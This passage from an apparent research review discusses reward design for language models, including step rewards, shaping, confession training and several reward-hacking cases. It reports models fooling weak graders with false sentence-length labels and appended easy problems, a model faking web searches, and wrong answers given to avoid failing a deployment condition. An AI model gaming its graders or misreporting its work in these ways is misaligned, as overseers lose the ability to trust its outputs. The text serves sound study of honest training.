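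Step rewards don't always lead to padding. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of many kinds of process reward on three model sizes and two datasets. None of the rewards gave a useful learning signal.

### Tying steps to the outcome

Several later methods make the reward for steps depend on the final result. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) compares such a method with two ordinary step rewards. With the ordinary step rewards, the model's reward rose quickly while its text became repetitive and its accuracy fell. The method tied to the outcome avoided this. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a code-generation method that rewards the reasoning only if the program runs correctly.

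Rewarding reasoning quality only when the answer is correct stops a model from collecting reward for good-looking reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims this guarantee for a reward that adds a quality score to correct answers. Its proof uses potential-based shaping, but the potential isn't zero at the end of the solution, so the finished solution's quality score remains as a bonus.

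Suppose a correct answer has a weight of 0.8, the quality score has a weight of 0.2, and wrong answers earn nothing. A policy that is right 95% of the time with a quality of 0.3 earns 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.817. One that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.9 earns 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.882. The less accurate policy earns more, so rewarding quality has changed which policy is optimal, though the loss of accuracy may be acceptable in return for better reasoning.

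Two other papers are more careful. *TACO* (2026), on models that use tools, rewards the change in a potential between two points in a run. It cites the invariance theorem but describes its use of the theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because its potential is approximate and training normalises the rewards across a group of responses. *Length Value Model* (2026) distinguishes a direct penalty on length, which changes what the model should do, from shaping with a network that predicts length. It recommends keeping that network fixed during training, as the standard guarantee requires.

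### Rewarding a model for confessing

The rule "if you broke an instruction, say so" is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it applies only after another duty has been broken. A bonus for obeying it could therefore reward a model for breaking instructions.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After answering a user, the model receives a prompt for a confession, in which it must list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and mention any uncertainties. A separate reward model grades the confession for completeness and accuracy. This reward applies only to the confession and does not affect the reward for the answer.

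This design has two safeguards against manufactured violations. The model earns reward for accurate reports, including reports that it complied. And training doesn't credit the answer with any reward for the confession that follows.

The second safeguard matters because the grader may find some truths easier to recognise than others. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that blatant cheating should be especially easy to confess convincingly, since the model can point to what it did. Compliance is harder to verify because the grader has to check every instruction. Suppose the expected rewards are as follows:

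| Behaviour | Answer | Confession | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply and report it | 6.00 | 0.85 | 6.85 |
| Cheat and confess | 5.95 | 0.95 | **6.90** |

The model does better to comply when the developer trains the answer only on the answer's reward, but cheating would be optimal if the developer trained the answer on the sum of the rewards.

Separating the rewards therefore removes the direct motive to misbehave in order to confess, but no other motive to misbehave. If cheating earned 7 for the answer instead of 5.95, the model would still do better to cheat, because admitting it wouldn't reduce its reward. Barak and colleagues compare the method to a tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep the profit. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

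Keeping the rewards for the answer and the confession separate removes a known incentive, but training the model to confess may still change its answers indirectly, because the same network writes both. OpenAI compared the model with a control trained without confessions, but neither article gives the two models' rates of misbehaviour, so the articles don't show whether confession training affected the answers.

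The evidence on honesty is better. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it hid or missed depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if it misbehaved in half of all cases, but 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

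In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, which fooled the grader. Its confessions became more accurate over the same period and eventually reported nearly all its failures to comply.

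The weak grader rewarded the false labels directly, which is a simpler explanation for their growing number than a model that misbehaves in order to confess. Barak and colleagues explain the difference between answers and confessions by how hard each is to verify. Even a grader that is bad at counting can verify a mistake once the model has pointed it out.

Their follow-up compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. After training, the model was much more likely to name the instruction it had broken when it had misbehaved. Training made little difference when it hadn't misbehaved, so there was no sign that the model had begun to confess to everything. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which checks whether the model deliberately gives wrong answers to avoid failing a deployment condition. In most of these cases, the model admitted the wrong answers but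 not the reason for them.

### Tool calls and a style that spread

A reward for using a tool can lead a model to use it unnecessarily. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI reports that a bug in the training of GPT-5.1 rewarded superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at deployment. The passage doesn't give the overall frequency of this behaviour or the size of the reward, so it supports the claim that such a reward can cause needless tool use, but it can't be used to estimate how large a reward is dangerous.

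Rewarding a style led ChatGPT to mention goblins more often. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that the instructions for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality asked for playful language. OpenAI found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures than to comparable answers that didn't. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of these mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

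The other third of the mentions came from responses where nobody had chosen that personality. *Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. Mentions fell but rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the personality. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause.

When the model used the Nerdy personality, the grader rewarded mentions of goblins. That reward alone didn't make them optimal anywhere else. The habit spread because a network can carry behaviour from one context into another, and later training can reinforce it. A designer who rewards an act only when its trigger is true can therefore still get that act when the trigger is false, even if the optimal policy would leave it out.

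### Format as a condition

Rahman and colleagues' experiments also show the effect of a format rule that carries no bonus of its own. Their graders initially accepted solutions in any format, and the model learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated one that it could solve. The graders judged the appended problem and gave full reward, while accuracy on the real tests fell to almost zero. With two of the three graders, this took only 50 to 100 training steps.

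This happened because the graders were mistaken about which problem to judge. The reward was meant for solving the original problem, but the model received it for solving an easy one that it had supplied itself, which makes the case resemble a manufactured trigger.

The researchers then required exactly one answer, with no text after it, and gave no reward to any response that broke this rule. Following the format earned no reward unless the grader also accepted the solution. Under this rule, training with their best grader gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 38% for training on the known correct answers.

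A separate bonus for the format would have been riskier, because a model can produce the right tags around a wrong answer. A bonus for clarifying questions would carry a similar risk, since the model could ask them even when the request was clear. None of these studies measured either bonus.
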